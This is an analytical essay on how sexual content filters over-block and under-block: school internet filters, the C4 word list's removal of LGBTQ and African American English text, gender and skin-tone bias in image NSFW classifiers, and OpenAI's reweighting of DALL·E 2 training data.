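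The majority's view that the picture is sexual may still be a reasonable basis for a warning label if the whole pool will see it. The vote becomes a problem when a classifier trained on it removes these pictures even though the community itself posts most of them, mainly for its own members.

### The panel and the jury

A merged vote, like a jury applying community standards, is supposed to represent the average person's view. But jurors hear the publisher's defence and argue before they decide, so one of them can explain what a garment or a joke means. Annotators usually work alone and don't hear from the person who made the picture. Jurors also come from a defined place. DIVE's raters came from two countries, but a classifier trained on their votes could end up being used on pictures from Brazil. A publisher can appeal against a verdict, as the cinema manager in *Jenkins* did, whereas someone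 whose post disappears can at best contest the removal, and will rarely learn that an annotator's vote contributed to it.

American criminal juries must also generally be unanimous. If the five raters in the first example had to be unanimous to call the picture sexual, they would do so only about 10% of the time, instead of 73%. A filter doesn't send anyone to prison, so it can reasonably use a lower standard of proof, but a bare majority is a very low standard for deleting a picture.

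Annotation has an advantage over a jury's unexplained verdict because a company can keep every annotator's vote and check whether one group was consistently outvoted. Rastogi and colleagues published their ratings, so this check is possible for DIVE.

The best argument for merging votes is that a filter must either show a picture or block it, and people can't debate each of a million uploads. Majority labels also make the filter's decisions easier to predict, since most people have a fair idea of what most other people consider sexual. The Supreme Court's disarray in the years after *Roth* shows the risk of having no common standard.

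That argument works well for hard-core pornography and photographs of Irish dogs, but less well for disputed pictures. In the first example, two separate panels of five would give opposite labels about 39% of the time, so a user could hardly have predicted the result. The classifier then learns the label given by whichever panel happened to see the picture.

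## Banned words and sites, from school filters to AI training data

The simplest sexual content filters compare web addresses or words with a blocklist and block any matches, without using a classifier or a panel of annotators. By 2002, 73% of American public schools and 43% of libraries used filtering software, according to InternetNews' *Study*. AI developers later used similar lists to choose training text for their models, although people had usually compiled the lists for other purposes.

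### The Kaiser test of 2002

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, requires schools and libraries that take certain federal funds to block images that are obscene, child pornography or "harmful to minors", a standard that local communities set (PBS NewsHour, *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says*, 2002). The Act covers images, but filters usually block a whole site, including its text.

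The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research organisation, had University of Michigan researchers test how this affected access to health information. They searched for 24 health topics and for pornography, then checked the results against six popular filters at three settings, according to Kaiser Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*. At the loosest setting, the filters blocked 1.4% of the health sites and 87% of the pornography. At the strictest, they blocked 24% of the health sites and 91% of the pornography. A school that switched from the loosest setting to the strictest would block about 17 times as many health sites, but only four percentage points more of the pornography.

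The strictest setting had a lower threshold for sex and, Government Technology reports, also covered subjects such as racism, violence and gambling. It blocked half of the sites about sexual health. Some filters blocked pages such as a federal guide to birth control and a page on genital herpes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The filters handled some searches badly at every setting. At the loosest, they blocked about a tenth of the non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", roughly seven times the rate for health sites in general. At the middle setting, they blocked 20% to 27% of those results and 5% of health sites. The ratio fell to between four and five, but a teenager searching for "gay" would have met at least twice as many blocked pages as at the loosest setting.

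KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concludes that filters can block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, as long as they are not on the strictest setting. One filter company called the study a major victory for filtering. But InternetNews reports that only one of the 20 school districts and library systems the researchers surveyed used the loosest setting.

Early filters also made mistakes on sites unrelated to gay people or health. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, collected examples. One filter classed a site of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, as sexually explicit. Another classed a fly-fishing site as pornography, and a third blocked the National Rifle Association but allowed groups that favour gun control. These anecdotes don't show how often filters made mistakes, but they suggest that much of the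 sorting was careless.

In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the Act for public libraries, partly because adults could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

### PFLAG v. Camdenton

In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri examined in detail how one blocklist came to block gay sites. Camdenton's schools used URL Blacklist, a free collection of site lists sorted by subject. Its creator, who worked under the name "Dr. Guardian" from a house in the British countryside, published no clear criteria for the categories.

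URL Blacklist took many of its addresses from DMOZ, a directory of good informational websites collected by volunteers. DMOZ had separate sections called "sexuality" and "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", the second with subsections on history, law and religion. More than 99% of the sites in both sections ended up in URL Blacklist's "sexuality" list, which Camdenton blocked, so a site could be blocked without anyone looking at it and finding it indecent. Sites hostile to gay people generally went under "religion", which Camdenton did not block, but Evangelicals Concerned, a religious site that supported gay people, went under "sexuality".

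PFLAG, an organisation for the families of gay people, identified 41 supportive sites on the list and tested them on five other school filters. None of the five blocked any of them as material covered by the Act. URL Blacklist also did poorly at its main purpose, blocking sexually explicit sites. It missed 30% of a sample of 500, while a rival product, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2%. CIPAFilter's developer ran that test and had an obvious interest in the result, but the gap is very large. He also found that his product would block only 2.4% of the sites on the "sexuality" list.

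The district pointed out that students could ask for a site to be unblocked. It had received about 2,000 requests in five or six years and granted about 80% of them, which suggests that it thought most of the disputed sites were harmless. A student who sued under the name Jane Doe said she was afraid that asking would expose her to more taunting. A school librarian testified that students can't know which sites are missing.

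All thirteen residents who spoke about the filter at a public meeting supported the district. Evidence of what local people will tolerate helps decide obscenity trials, but here Judge Nanette Laughrey cited the residents' comments, along with a school board member's, as evidence that the district meant to discriminate. She gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as configured. *Court Orders Missouri School District to Stop Censoring LGBT Websites*, by the ACLU, which brought the case, reports that the district would change to a filter without this bias.

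Laughrey objected, however, to the district hiding one side of an argument. She wrote that if it had excluded everything about gay people, for and against, she would have applied a more lenient test of whether the decision was reasonable. So a filter that removes the whole subject may be easier to defend in court than one that removes one side, though students would learn even less. The First Amendment does not bind private companies that make lists or train models.

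### School filters since then

Twelve years later, The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) found much the same thing in another Missouri district, using filter records its reporters obtained from 16 districts in 11 states. The Rockwood district blocked younger students from visiting the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people, but let them read Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group that publishes material against gay rights. High school students could reach the Trevor Project only because someone had asked for access.

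The categories that districts choose from explain part of this. Securly, whose filter more than 20,000 schools use, has a category called "sexual content" for sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy sites that contain no pornography. The separate category may help schools allow these sites for suitable ages, as the company says, but an administrator who sees "sexual content" on a list of things to block will probably tick it. Two competitors, iboss and Lightspeed, dropped similar categories after an ACLU campaign.

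The Markup picked many of the districts because they had made news by banning library books, so the sample doesn't represent the country. Even in this sample, only a handful of districts blocked sex education sites. No district had pornography or nudity among its ten most blocked categories, which were mostly games, social media and advertisements. These rankings are weak evidence of over-blocking, because few students probably look for pornography at school and the logs also count blocked parts of pages. Ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal.

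Surveys cover more schools but measure only what people believe. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that 28% of American teachers said their school blocked LGBTQ content, and 92% said it blocked explicit content. At schools that used filters, 71% of students and 68% of teachers said the filters had blocked material needed for schoolwork. A larger share of Black and Hispanic students than of white students thought their school was more likely to block content about students of colour.

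Students can't easily tell why a page is blocked. A 15-year-old Californian told CalMatters (2025) that her school had blocked an article about LGBTQ rights in the online magazine *Slate*, but the filter had blocked all of *Slate*. In a survey, she could reasonably have reported this as blocked LGBTQ content, though the article's subject had nothing to do with the block.

Some filters still search for banned strings of letters. In September 2026 a Texas district said its filter had blocked a student's search for "Trump" because it detected "rum", according to WBAP's *SBOE Member* (2026).

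### The word list behind C4

The best-known word list in AI, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", was created to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as racist and homophobic slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces how the list came to be used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers made C4 from a copy of the web taken in April 2019 and used it to train the language model T5. They first removed text that did not look like ordinary English prose, then discarded every page containing any word on the list.

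The list works well enough for its original purpose, filtering search suggestions, because users can still type a blocked word such as "sex" themselves. C4's filter removes an entire page if the word appears on it even once.

Long pages are especially likely to go. Suppose that a listed word turns up by chance once in every 10,000 words of harmless writing. A page of n words then survives with probability

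(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

A 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal, and a 4,000-word medical review has a 33% chance. The C4 totals fit this pattern, since the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. Some of the long documents it removed were no doubt pornographic stories.

Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 made with and without the list. They sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary and judged 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, to be largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% were also meant to be removed, because C4's makers wanted to exclude hateful language too, and a pornographic page can land in a cluster that is mostly about something else. Even so, the list is a very imprecise filter for sexual content.

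They also checked 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal,

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and removed) / (P(mentioned) × P(removed)) ],

which is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if documents that mention the word disappear more often than average. Words for sexual orientation scored highest. They included "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", but also "heterosexual".

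The result for "heterosexual" can't be explained simply as bias against gay people. But writers seldom call a married man and woman heterosexual, while they often use "lesbian" or "same-sex" when writing about two married women. If the program treats a hyphen as a gap between words, it will find the banned word "sex" in "same-sex marriage", which may be why the removed pages included legislative debates on the subject.

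The researchers read a random sample of the removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Judging by the percentages, the sample seems to have included 50 documents for each word. If so, the margins of error are wide, about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". The figures are shares of the removed documents, so they are not false positive rates.

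### Whose English the list removed

The audit's most quoted finding is that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. A document in African American English was almost seven times as likely to be removed as one in White-aligned English. In the finished C4, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English.

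Dodge and colleagues did not know who had written any of these pages. They used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity for the places the tweets came from. The model estimates how closely a text's vocabulary resembles each group's, and Dodge and colleagues gave each document the most likely label. A white teenager's post quoting rap lyrics could therefore be labeled African American English, and a Black lawyer's article would probably be labeled White-aligned.

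In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics, check C4 texts that the model had labeled as their dialect. The readers found identifiable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names such as Lil Wayne.

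The 42% figure therefore partly reflects something other than how Black Americans write, possibly web pages full of song titles, which often contain swear words. However, Deas and colleagues also looked for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them were less frequent in the texts that passed the word-list filter. This suggests that the list removed real dialect and not just lists of rappers, though the program that detected the features was not designed for web text.

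They also used the same dialect model to count the documents in each version of C4. Their count is in the last row below, after the audit's overall totals.

| | Without the word list | With the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Words and punctuation marks | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |
| Documents labelled African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

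Even without the word list, only 0.11% of the documents had the African American label. The list lowered that share, but such text was scarce mostly for other reasons, such as C4's other filters and what people put on the web. Deas and colleagues likewise think that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering.

As its users intended, the list also reduced the share of texts that annotators rated as inappropriate for a model to produce or as reinforcing stereotypes. They still rated 28.9% of the remaining texts as inappropriate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes, partly because people had written banned words with asterisks or odd spellings. The annotators hardly agreed on either question, so both percentages are rough.

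### Site lists and newer filters

Some corpus builders block web addresses instead of words. The UT1 blocklist, maintained by Fabrice Prigent at a university in Toulouse, sorts sites into subjects such as gambling and adult material. Schools commonly use it to filter internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in OSCAR, a large collection of web text in many languages. Developers have also used the list on a large Japanese corpus.

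An address list would keep a medical article containing the word "sex" unless its site was listed. But listing a site excludes everything on it, and UT1 includes several social networks because some of their users post pornography.

OSCAR reduces this risk by labeling documents as adult instead of deleting them. A developer can still remove every labeled document, but can read a sample first, and an outside auditor can count how many would be removed. With C4, Dodge and colleagues had to recover the discarded pages before they could study them.

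C4's word list has had a lasting effect. Abadji and colleagues note that mC4, the multilingual version, was also built with a bad-word filter, and some of the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined contain C4 itself. Anyone who trains on those corpora inherits the removals, even if they have never seen the list. It is much harder to establish how many developers still used such lists in 2025 and 2026, because the newest corpora in the study by Deas and colleagues date from 2024, and the companies behind models such as GPT-4o have not released their training data.

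Many newer corpora are instead filtered with models that score text for language, toxicity or quality, much as image datasets are filtered with classifiers. "Quality" can mean resembling Wikipedia or having educational value. A page can now be excluded from the training data even if no one classed it as sexual.

Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents in 12 collections of training text. The lowest share, about one document in 110,000, was in FineWeb-Edu, which its makers restricted to educational material. The next lowest was 0.007%, in RedPajama. The highest was in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool from which developers make their own selection.

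The researchers then ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of African American and White-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep the White-aligned ones. But the researchers had chosen documents that the dialect model labelled with a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4, the annotators had found real features of the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts. Some filters may only have been rejecting lists of artists' names, which most developers would want to remove.

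A second test used transcripts of real conversations between speakers of African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep these transcripts than lyrics or tweets. That is mildly reassuring, but the test included no transcripts of white speakers for comparison. A much better test would give the filters conversations on the same subjects in both dialects.

### Does the missing text change the model?

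Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on such data "will perform poorly" on text from and about minorities, and called this a direct consequence of the removals. This is plausible, because a model can't easily learn a way of speaking that is rare in its training data. But Dodge and colleagues did not train any models to test this, and Deas and colleagues studied only the data, so neither paper shows that the word list changed how a model behaves.

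Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without the list, so a laboratory could test the list's effect by training two otherwise identical models, one on each version, and comparing how well they understand African American English or answer questions about gay relationships.

A model trained without the list would not necessarily do better. In the audit's sample, 78% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" were offensive or sexual, so restoring all the removed documents that mention the word might make the model associate it more strongly with pornography.

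## Image classifiers and the people they misjudge

Developers filter photographs with classifiers because word lists don't work on images. Leu and colleagues tested three free classifiers on about 22,700 photographs of people and found that all three wrongly flagged women more often than men. The gap ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 28, which seems partly due to differences in how the classifiers work.

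### Three ways to score a picture

One of the three is an image network built on InceptionV3, a standard design for recognising objects. Its developer trained it on an undisclosed number of pictures from the web. The makers of RedCaps, a large collection of captioned images, used it to decide which images to leave out.

The other two rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images so that a picture's embedding would be close to its caption's. LAION, the group behind LAION-5B, trained a small network on about 242,000 pictures to turn a CLIP embedding into a single NSFW score. LAION offered this classifier to people who wanted to filter LAION-5B themselves, but didn't use it to clean the collection.

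The safety checker in Stable Diffusion v1.5 needs no further training. Its makers converted a set of sexual concepts into embeddings in advance, and the checker compares each new picture with all of them. For a picture x and a concept c, the similarity is

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|),

which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. One concept above its limit is enough to black out the picture. Leu and colleagues count 17 undisclosed concepts, while Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, count 20 and give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples. A user who gets a black rectangle has no way of telling which concept the picture resembled.

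### Women and men

The photographs came from two collections. Google gathered its Conceptual Captions (GCC) automatically from the web, with few restrictions, whereas MSCOCO mostly shows everyday scenes. Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for the image network and the CLIP classifier, and ran the similarity checker as supplied. These are the shares of photographs that each one wrongly flagged:

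| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP classifier | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Similarity checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

The CLIP classifier flagged nearly one in five GCC photographs of women, 28 times its rate for men. On MSCOCO, the ratio was about six. The image network's rates for women and men on GCC differed by only one percentage point, but the women's rate was still about six times the men's.

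The similarity checker looks much fairer, partly because many of its mistakes have nothing to do with anyone's sex. It flags pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because they resemble one of the undisclosed concepts. It flagged 131 pictures in a control set of 11,685 without people, while the image network flagged ten and the CLIP classifier flagged one.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The image network wrongly flagged ten of the 11,685 control pictures, which is 0.09%, but the paper gives 0.397%. The paper also describes the network's error rate on MSCOCO, about 0.4%, as similar to its rate on the control set. The MSCOCO rate is actually about five times as high, so the image network also makes more mistakes on pictures with people in them. For the CLIP classifier on GCC, the separate rates for women and men imply about 795 wrong flags, but the paper gives 834.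 Even if the other 39 were all photographs of men, the men's rate would rise only to 1.2%.

I worry more about the photographs themselves. Leu and colleagues counted every one as harmless, although they describe some as having a more sexually explicit tone. If GCC contains more women in lingerie than men in underpants, some of the gap reflects what people put on the web. They answer that most of the flagged women were playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. They also noticed that many of the few flagged men looked feminine or didn't conform to expectations of how men look, but they didn't count these men or compare them with men whose photographs weren't flagged.

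*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) used the same GCC annotations to compare older similarity-based filters with vision-language models, which can look at a picture and explain their decision in words. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women, so the choice of model can reverse the direction of the bias. If the women's photographs were simply more revealing, one would expect every reasonable filter to remove more of them. Asking for written reasons didn't reliably reduce the bias, but it gave people something to inspect.

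### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. On GCC, the CLIP classifier flagged 8.4% of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of people with darker skin. C4's word list, by contrast, disproportionately removed text in African American English, so sexual content filters don't all affect the same minorities most.

The samples were very unequal, with 8,607 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 1,048 of darker-skinned people, so Leu and colleagues urge caution. The small sample makes the rate for darker-skinned people less certain, but it doesn't make it lower. The 1.9% represents 20 photographs, which gives a margin of roughly 1.2% to 2.9%, so chance is unlikely to explain this particular gap. The image network's rate for darker skin, however, rests on a single photograph. A more likely problem is that the two groups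 differ in other ways. If women make up a larger share of the lighter-skinned group, the gap between the sexes will also appear as a gap between skin tones, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

A low false positive rate may not benefit darker-skinned people either. A classifier trained mostly on pornography with white performers might pass harmless pictures of Black women but also miss explicit ones, including pictures shared without consent. Leu and colleagues did not measure missed images, so we can't tell from their audit whether this happened.

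The text and the table disagree about which two tools flagged children most. According to the text, they were the image network and the CLIP classifier, but the table shows the image network and the similarity checker. The CLIP classifier flagged only 1.2% of children but 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29. Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy. A company might reasonably want a person to review such pictures, but that is harder to justify for a picture of a woman eating lunch.

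### What the heatmaps suggest

Leu and colleagues also made heatmaps showing which parts of each picture most affected its score. For the image network, they used a method that traces the score back through the network's layers. For the two CLIP designs, they covered random patches of the picture and recorded how the score changed.

The CLIP classifier's heatmaps centred on faces in almost every picture, even the more explicit ones. In one photograph, the hot spot was on a woman's face although the man beside her was wearing much less. The image network's heatmaps often highlighted hands, women's faces and people eating. In pictures of people eating, the similarity checker's heatmaps highlighted the area around the food instead of the mouth.

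These examples fit the error rates, but they are weak evidence alone. The paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, and a face is the most prominent thing in many photographs. A heatmap also can't show why a face raises the score. One possible cause is CLIP's training. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) points to a unit inside one version of CLIP as a sign that pornography remained in the training images. If that pornography mostly showed women, CLIP could have learned to associate women's faces with sex before anyone built a filter on it.

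One way to find out what raises a classifier's score is to change one thing in a picture and score it again. Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur, did this with pictures of himself for The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023). When he posed bare-chested in long trousers, Microsoft's tool scored the picture below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and to 99% when someone held the bra next to him. He was showing no more skin in those pictures, so the bra must have raised the score.

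### The commercial tools

Mauro and another journalist ran hundreds of photographs through image-moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One, from the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to do a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for raciness, Microsoft's classified it as sexually explicit with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Google's tool rated a picture of a pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy, and Microsoft's classified it as suggestive with 90% confidence.

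Amazon's label for the breast examination may follow its rule correctly, since the company counts a visible female nipple as explicit. An Amazon spokesperson said the service only returns labels and doesn't decide what is appropriate. That defence doesn't work for Microsoft's score, because a breast examination is not sexual in any ordinary sense.

The journalists also compared a picture of two women in underwear with a picture of two men in underwear. Microsoft's tool scored the women's picture 96% for raciness and the men's 14%. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the women's picture got eight views in an hour and the men's got 655. The Guardian suggests that LinkedIn hid the women's picture because of a score like this. That may be right, but the reach of a single post varies for many reasons, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it ranks posts this way.

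Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. Neither she nor the newspaper gave error rates. A few dramatic photographs out of hundreds can't show whether false positives are more common for women, though the bra test is hard to dismiss.

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, used better-matched pictures, though they were not studying sexual content. They tested commercial tools on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all wear business clothes and face the camera, and on pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter. The tools gave images of women three times as many labels about physical appearance as images of men. These labels were often correct, but the researchers argued that a tool can label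 every picture correctly and still be biased in which correct labels it gives. A raciness score could be biased in the same way.

### When everyone is naked

Nude paintings allow a fairer comparison of men and women, because both are undressed. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three other free classifiers: NudeNet; OpenNSFW2, which is based on Yahoo's filter; and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They used 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 143 contemporary works that social media companies had removed. Unlike Leu and colleagues, they also measured how often the classifiers failed to flag pornography, using 3,043 pictures from Reddit.

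| Classifier | Female nudes flagged | Male nudes flagged | Removed art flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 34.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 47.9% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 21.5% | 27.8% |

NudeNet and Private Detector were stricter with women, by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7. OpenNSFW2 was very slightly stricter with men overall, and more clearly for works from 1800 to 1850, where it flagged 55.7% of male nudes and 45.5% of female ones. These gaps are far smaller than the CLIP classifier's on photographs. Clothing, pose and context may explain much of the gap in ordinary photographs, but the classifiers also differ, and nobody has run the same ones on both artworks and photographs.

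All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt works, and 75 of these (93%) included a woman. The collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones, so even a filter that ignored sex would have produced a figure of about 80%.

Private Detector flagged the fewest WikiArt nudes, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity and no better at recognising art. NudeNet flagged almost as few of the WikiArt nudes and missed far less pornography.

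Social media companies had removed all 143 contemporary works, but each classifier flagged fewer than half of them. The companies may use stricter classifiers, or their rules may explain the difference. Two thirds of the works were photographs or looked like photographs, and Meta's allowance for "real world art" doesn't cover every artist's photograph of a naked woman.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 26,400 portraits from plain prompts, such as a request for a front photo of an intelligent Asian woman. An NSFW classifier flagged the women more often than the men. But the generators had also given the women more bare shoulders and cleavage, whatever adjective was in the prompt. The classifier may have labeled those pictures accurately, but a user who wanted an ordinary portrait of a woman would still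 be more likely to have it blocked than one who wanted a portrait of a man.

### How much the filters miss

Qu and colleagues scored filters on both kinds of error. Their measure, F1, combines precision P, the share of flagged pictures that really break the rule, with recall R, the share of rule-breaking pictures that the filter catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On sexual pictures, where a perfect filter would score 1, Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.785, above NudeNet's 0.624 and below the 0.847 of GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model. The checker did better on real pictures (0.833) than on the AI-generated ones it is meant to check (0.727). It covers only sexual content, so a user can get a gory picture past it without a workaround.

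The score was lower partly because the older filters often missed nudity in an artistic style, which Qu and colleagues counted as an error. Riccio and colleagues treated all artistic nudity as safe and would have counted some of the same decisions as correct, so no filter can satisfy both definitions. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe when it is art.

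Filters can also let through much of what they should block. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared commercial moderation tools with people's judgements of AI-generated pictures, covering violence, self-harm, stereotypes and hate speech as well as sex. The tools were usually right when they flagged a picture, but they missed a lot of harmful material. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard, Meta's safety model, missed more photographs of naked people than the other language models tested, though both did better on cartoons.

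So over-blocking is a serious fault in some filters and a minor one in others. None of these three studies reports misses separately for women and men. Akyon and Temizel complained in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) that the collections used to test nudity filters were too narrow, and they still seem to be.

### People nobody has tested

No published audit appears to give false positive rates for transgender people, disabled people, fat people or women who are breastfeeding. The annotations in both of Leu and colleagues' collections label people as women or men by appearance, so a transgender woman's photograph could be labelled as either, or be excluded if the annotators were unsure. The flagged men who looked feminine are a reason to measure these rates, but they are not enough to estimate them.

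Over-blocking of fat people has at least a plausible mechanism, because early nudity filters measured how much of a picture was skin. Suppose a filter blocks any picture that is more than 30% skin, and two women pose in the same style of bikini at the same distance from the camera. If skin fills 25% of the thinner woman's picture and 35% of the larger woman's, the filter blocks only the larger woman's. Riccio and colleagues mention this problem in older filters but did not test for it in newer ones. In *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility* (2024), fat people told interviewers that TikTok's automated moderation had wrongly treated their videos as NSFW. Interviews can establish that people experience this, but not whether it happens to them more often than to thin people who post similar videos.

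The evidence on breastfeeding is just as thin. The Guardian interviewed Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of breastfeeding and pregnancy whose business depends on Instagram. The three commercial tools rated some of her pictures as racy, nudity or even explicitly sexual. She said she now covers nipples in her work, though she finds doing so offensive to women. Her account of the harm is persuasive, but a single case is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

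An auditor could test a classifier fairly easily by photographing consenting volunteers with different bodies in the same clothes, pose and lighting, then comparing the scores the photos receive. For breastfeeding, the auditor could photograph the same woman holding her baby while feeding and while not feeding, with the same amount of breast visible. The main obstacles would be consent and privacy, since many people would hesitate to put such pictures in a public collection.

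### When the filter chooses the training data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how filtering training data can affect a model. DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI says it first removed violent and sexual pictures with its own classifiers. To train these classifiers, it started with a few hundred examples of each kind, then had people label pictures that the classifiers had flagged or might be missing.

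OpenAI set the filters' thresholds to catch as many rule-breaking pictures as possible, reasoning that it could add pictures later but could hardly undo a model's training on one. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures broke no rule.

To see the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered pictures and one on the unfiltered ones. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. In the captions, the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on C4's word list.

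That difference looks too small to explain the missing women. If the two words had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. Averages over the whole collection can hide much larger changes in particular kinds of picture, and a model may exaggerate an imbalance in its training data.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original collection may have shown women in more sexualised settings, so even a perfect filter would remove more images of them. The classifiers may also have been biased, despite efforts to prevent this. The caption counts can't distinguish between these causes.

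The company's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more. If a filter removes three quarters of the dogs and half of the cats, counting each surviving dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. If p is the probability it gives for "unfiltered", the picture's weight in training is

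w = p / (1 − p).

A picture with p = 0.8 is of a kind four times as common in the unfiltered collection as in the filtered one, so it counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude so that it would recognise the broad kinds of picture that had become scarcer, rather than learn exactly which pictures the filters removed.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can only adjust the images that remain after filtering. If the filters remove every picture of a woman breastfeeding, reweighting can't restore any of them, and it gives more weight to the pictures of women that passed the filters.

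OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company then loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent content and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. Changing the filters is better than reweighting because it keeps the harmless pictures.

DALL·E 3 also checks finished images with a classifier that, like LAION's, puts a small model on top of CLIP. OpenAI first labelled the training pictures by whether the prompt seemed unsafe, which didn't work well because an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture. It then corrected the labels using Microsoft's score for "racy" images, with a threshold chosen by inspecting 1,024 pictures by hand. On one of OpenAI's test sets, the correction cut the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6% and hardly changed the share of racy pictures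 caught.

That is a large improvement. It also means that OpenAI borrowed part of its standard from Microsoft, whose tool had reacted so strongly to a bra. The card gives no error rates for women and men, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's checker has the same problem. When the checker flags a picture, the system can generate a new one and steer it away from anything racy. If the flag was a mistake, the user may get a different picture of a woman instead of a refusal, and might never notice.

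A filter that is not designed to detect sexual content can also remove material about some groups more than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures. Developers commonly use CLIP to score how well each caption matches its picture, and keep only the good matches. This step was more likely to exclude material related to LGBTQ people, older women and younger men. CommonPool's makers had already applied an NSFW filter. Hong and colleagues did not audit that filter by group, but they found that it had left many sexually explicit images in the collection.

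### Violence that the tools do not recognise

Filters that flag images of bras can still miss images of assault. Tranchese (2026), in *What counts as harm?*, tested whether commercial moderation tools detected violence against women in 100 thumbnails from mainstream pornography. The tools could tag weapons or blood as violent, but not strangulation, gagging or restraint.

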